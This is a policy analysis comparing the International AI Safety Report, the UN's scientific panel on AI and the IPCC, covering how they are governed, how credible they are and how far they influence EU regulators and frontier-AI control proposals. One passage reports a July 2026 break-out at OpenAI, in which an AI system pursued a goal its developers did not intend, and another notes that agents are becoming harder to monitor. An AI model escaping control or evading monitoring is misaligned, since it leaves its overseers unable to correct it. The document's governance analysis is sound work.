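More than 30 people wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It covers dangers from the most capable general-purpose AI, such as cyber attacks and loss of control, and makes no policy recommendations. Governments take part mainly through an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member. The nominees and 18 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, comment on a draft, but the writers decide which comments to accept. The UK government commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

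The UN panel has a broader subject. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except in military uses. They publish an annual report and shorter briefs, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. More than 2,600 people applied, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

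Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not specify which ones disqualify a candidate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counts four members of the UN panel who work mainly for large American technology companies. The AI Act's rules would normally keep employees of AI developers off the EU's panel.

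Oweke also recalls that governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money. That office coordinates it anyway, with staff from other agencies. The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists nine UN officials as "rapporteurs", whereas at EMA a rapporteur is an expert on the committee. Three more people helped with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration, a safeguard that the rules for the AI Act's panel do not provide.

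The usual model for both groups is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies created in 1988.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing people | Nominate the advisory panel | Can nominate candidates; vote on the final list | Nominate authors, whom an elected bureau selects |
| Main backers | UK government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Governments, through voluntary contributions |
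| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN digital technology office, with other agencies | Small staff at the World Meteorological Organization |
| Who approves the text | The chair and writers | The panel, by "broad consensus" | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| Time between main reports | About one year | One year | Six to seven years |

### What line-by-line approval buys and costs

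Governments agree on the outline of an IPCC report before scientists start work. The scientists then spend several years writing it, while outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Because the full report can run to thousands of pages, the authors also draft a short summary for policymakers. At a final session, government delegates go through this summary one sentence at a time. They can propose changes, but the authors can reject any wording that the full report does not support. The delegates move on to the next sentence only when no government objects. Governments accept the full report without editing its sentences.

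A government that has agreed to every sentence of a report will find it hard to dismiss the findings later. Negotiators can then start from a shared account of the science and argue about what to do. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, closely links the IPCC's six major reports to climate agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. That link does not prove that the reports influenced the agreements, since governments that wanted a treaty also had reason to commission the science.

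Governments can approve a scientific panel's summary as accurate without accepting its implications. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have "welcomed" the same report.

The procedure also lets governments remove material from a summary. In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures that sorted emissions by countries' income, because some delegations feared the figures would count against them in the treaty talks. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. A summary may therefore omit the findings most awkward for the governments with the most at stake, even when every remaining sentence is true.

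For AI, those governments would be the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Under the IPCC's rules, either could block a sentence about the risks of its own companies' products. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council seek consensus on the UN panel's final report but be able to approve it by a two-thirds majority, which would allow it to outvote either country. But the outvoted government would not be committed to the text, and getting that commitment is the main reason for asking governments to approve it.

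Oweke recounts that in the negotiations on the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding its work, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution gives governments no say over the panel's text. They discuss the findings separately, at an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026 and drew on the panel's preliminary report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The chairs of the next session, in New York in 2027, must seek agreement among governments on priorities for international AI governance. This separation protects the scientists' wording, but because governments don't approve the report, they can ignore it without contradicting themselves.

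They also keep some indirect control, because the panel depends on voluntary contributions and the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

David Cash, William Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, proposed a widely used test of whether scientific advice will affect what people do. Advice has *credibility* if its audience considers the evidence and arguments scientifically sound. It has *salience* if it is relevant to a decision the audience has to make and arrives in time. It has *legitimacy* if the audience believes the process was fair and considered differing values and interests. They found that efforts to improve one quality often damaged another, and that audiences judged the same advice differently.

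The IPCC does best on credibility, thanks to its several rounds of review and its careful wording. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. AI researchers have less basis for such estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's code of practice tells companies to use "state of the art" methods to model systemic risk, although experts do not agree on what the state of the art is. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model that people use in countless settings. An international panel can therefore summarise the research fairly and still not give regulators a number to put in a rule.

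Strict standards of evidence would also exclude much important information. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that relying on peer-reviewed research would leave out the most current information, which AI companies hold. The International AI Safety Report accepts other sources if its writers judge them to be of high quality. That keeps it up to date, but readers have to trust the writers' judgement. The UN panel worked even faster, producing its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting. Its briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

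The AI groups do better than the IPCC on salience, largely because they are faster. The UN panel's preliminary report mentions a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow between three and eight times in a year and double at least ten times in a six-year IPCC cycle. Even an annual report could be badly out of date by the time the next one appeared.

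A regulator also needs advice on matters it can decide. Much of the UN panel's preliminary report falls outside the AI Office's powers, such as its discussion of how well models work in African languages. The panel's first brief was much closer to the Office's work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the brief's findings on the July break-out at OpenAI. The scientists found that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to do so. They also warned that stopping this incident did not prove people could control more capable systems. The brief came out on 21 September, while the AI Office was questioning developers about their security.

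The UN panel has the stronger claim to legitimacy with most governments. Its members come from every region, and 117 countries voted to appoint them. The International AI Safety Report has government nominees from every continent, but one government commissioned it and supplies much of its staff. An engineer at the AI Office may care only whether a test result is sound. Legitimacy matters more when the EU tries to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

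The UN panel could lose some of that legitimacy if its members advocate policies. On 23 September Bengio briefed the UN Security Council as the panel's co-chair and also called for licensing the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Members serve in a personal capacity and can hold political opinions. But the panel may not prescribe policy, and a government that dislikes licensing now has a reason to treat the panel's scientific findings as part of a campaign.

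### From citation to influence

A California law shows how citations can make a report seem more influential than it was. In June 2025, a group of scholars convened by the state's governor published a report on AI policy that cited the first International AI Safety Report. That September, California adopted SB 53, which sets binding rules for AI companies and cites the group's work. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, had already got a bill with stricter safety duties through the legislature in August 2024, five months before the first full International AI Safety Report appeared, but the governor vetoed it. The international report therefore cannot have given Wiener the idea, though it may have helped a narrower version win the governor's support, which Boswell would call a substantiating use.

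Citations also don't show how one body influences another through people who work with both. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer helped to write the Californian report and belong to the International AI Safety Report's writing group. Several other contributors to the international report have formal roles in the EU or the UN.

| Person | Role in the 2026 International AI Safety Report | Other roles |
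|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Co-chair of the UN panel; member of the AI Act's panel; a chair of the EU's code of practice |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Informal reviewer | Chair of the AI Act's panel |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Chapter lead | Member of the AI Act's panel |
| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser | A chair of the EU's code of practice |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser | Member of the UN panel |
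| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser | Member of the UN panel |

These groups look like the beginnings of an epistemic community in Haas's sense, and ideas move between them. Both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's preliminary report describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Some of the same people worked on both reports, but an official who reads the warning in each may take the second as independent confirmation.

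The best evidence that an international panel influenced the AI Office comes from the autumn of 2026. The UN panel warned that AI agents were becoming harder to monitor. The AI Act's panel took up the subject at its special meeting 18 days later, and the AI Office afterwards raised it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio belongs to both panels, so the concern could easily have passed from one to the other. But the summer's incidents could also have led each panel to take it up independently. An early draft of the special meeting's agenda would help show which happened.

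The dispute over glyphosate is stronger evidence of influence, because the EU's renewal of its approval stopped being routine soon after the World Health Organization's cancer agency published its verdict. The agency had no power over the EU, but it had assessed a product that was awaiting an EU decision. The AI groups mostly publish general surveys. They would probably have more influence if they assessed a specific model or test method shortly before a regulator had to rule on it.

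EU law gives officials another reason to read international panels' reports. Officials who want to reject their own scientists' opinion need scientific reasons, and an international report could supply some of them. A company could also use the same report against the Commission.

### Governments that withheld support

The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second, and unlike China, it has no nominee on the advisory panel. American companies still reviewed the draft and American academics helped to write it, so the report probably lost little expertise. But the refusal makes the findings easier for American officials to ignore.

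The United States went further at the UN in February 2026, when it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and only Paraguay joined it in voting against them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer quoted the delegate as refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and reported US concern that the selection had not been transparent. Since the panel can only publish assessments, the objection about overreach seems to be mainly about what the panel might lead to. The complaint about transparency has more substance. The United Kingdom, which supported the panel, also urged its members to publish how they would use evidence and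 handle disagreements.

Ukraine supported the panel too, but abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank. The EU welcomed the appointments and called the panel's scientific excellence and independence "essential to its legitimacy".

China asked the panel to prioritize helping countries build their own AI capacity. In November the panel published a brief on that subject, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. China may have influenced the choice of topic, but the resolution had already linked the panel's work to capacity-building, and many developing countries wanted it too.

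### The Finnish-Norwegian call for an international institution

On 21 September 2026, the day the UN panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, the leaders of Finland and Norway called for stronger control of the most advanced AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and they wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

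Such an institution would do much more than the existing panels, which can summarise research but cannot verify what companies tell them. The call does not specify who would set the thresholds, whether inspectors could enter company premises, or what would happen to a country that refused. The cautious verb "explore" probably made it easier for governments as different as Canada, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates to sign.

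The UN panel's brief came out on the same day as the call, so it is unlikely to have persuaded the leaders unless they had seen it in advance. The call mentions warnings from "leading scientists and executives" but doesn't name any panel. Earlier reports may have made the leaders more receptive, but the incidents had given them a more vivid reason to act.

Support for the call grew quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 on 25 September, still without the United States or China. The American objections in February concerned the UN panel, but they would apply with more force to an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. China is building up its own alternative in Shanghai, a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

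The EU's position is not fully settled. Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the Commission, which gives the proposal political support from the institution that enforces the AI Act. But only eight of the EU's 27 national governments were among the first signatories, and France was not. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the member states, which would have to agree on a common position before the EU could negotiate a treaty on their behalf.

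*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The pledge, which Finland joined, covers some of what the leaders had asked for in September, though they had wanted the testing to be mandatory.
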